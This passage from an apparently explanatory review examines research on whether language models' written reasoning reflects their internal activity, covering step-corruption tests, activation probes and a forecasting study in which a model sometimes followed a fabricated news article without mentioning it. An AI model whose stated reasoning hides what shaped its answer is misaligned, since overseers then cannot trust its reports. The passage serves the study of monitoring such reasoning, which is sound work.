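M is the model's score for the correct next token minus its highest score for any other token. M₁ is the value with the intact chain, and M₂ is the value with the corrupted one. If M falls from 8 to 2, the loss is 75%. A negative loss means that the corruption made the model more confident. (The researchers also divide both values by a constant for each model, but the constant cancels out.)

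One task used invented categories, as in "every wumpus is a zumpus". Besides corrupting steps, Ye and colleagues trained probes to read the final true-or-false answer from the activations during the reasoning:

| Model | Correct answers | Loss of confidence | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 100% | 84.3% | 91.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 20.6% | 91.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | −52.5% | 91.7% |

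The probes did equally well on all three models, although corrupting the steps affected the models very differently. Reading an answer from the activations therefore does not show that the written steps produced it. The scores could also be similar because one answer was much more common than the other, so they are weak evidence of what each model represents.

In a bracket-matching task, a probe recovered the number of open brackets from Gemma's activations in 82% of cases, but Gemma answered none of the questions correctly. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had information it did not use. They also say they measured confidence only where the model's original answer was correct, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 0%.

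The study reports that a step's influence peaks 70–85% of the way through the chain and then declines, but the peaks it lists for the nine combinations of model and task range from 63% to 100%. Deleting later steps also removes any later statement of the answer, so Garcia's objection to other corruption tests applies here.

### Evidence that the reasoning leaves out

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) studies an 8-billion-parameter model that forecasts events from news articles. The model gives an answer and the probability that the answer is right, and a probe estimates the same probability from the model's activations. The researchers removed one article at a time and compared the change in the stated probability with the change in the probe's estimate.

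Removing an article moved the model's stated probability by more than five percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460, the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated answers to the same question. The probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of these 107 cases. When the researchers added a fabricated article, the model acknowledged its influence more often. It followed and cited the article on 81.2% of 489 questions, and followed it without mentioning it on 2.5%.

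Across all the removals and additions, changes in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.565 with changes in the stated probability, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation for changes in the wording was only 0.215, but that figure excludes the additions, so the two are not directly comparable.

The probe estimates whether a forecast is right but does not identify a bad inference, so Sarfati and colleagues overstate what it does when they call it a lie detector. The stated probability also estimates whether the forecast is right, so the two should tend to move together. Someone who has the forecasts with and without an article can see without the probe that the article mattered. Probes that read the activations before the model had written any reasoning predicted correct forecasts about as well as a probe used late in the reasoning (AUC-ROC of about 0.76 for both), so much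 of the signal must come from the question and the articles.

### Access, cost and scale

All these methods need access to the model's internal activity, which companies rarely give outsiders for their commercial models. A probe also works only on the model it was trained for, whereas a process reward model can score text from any source.

ReProbe and CRV require very different amounts of computation. Training ReProbe took four GPU-hours, not counting the labelling. For CRV, Zhao and colleagues used 32 high-end processors to train the transcoders on text from a collection of 10 billion tokens. CRV must also build a graph for every step. They describe it as a scientific instrument, not a practical verifier.

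CRV's results come from a single 8-billion-parameter model on short calculations. Ye and colleagues used three models of 6.7 to 9 billion parameters and 100 examples per task. The comparison of probes with forecasts used one 8-billion-parameter model. Ni and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues included a 72-billion-parameter model. They evaluated that model's probe only by cross-validation on 100 problems, and did not test whether changing the model's activations could correct its errors.
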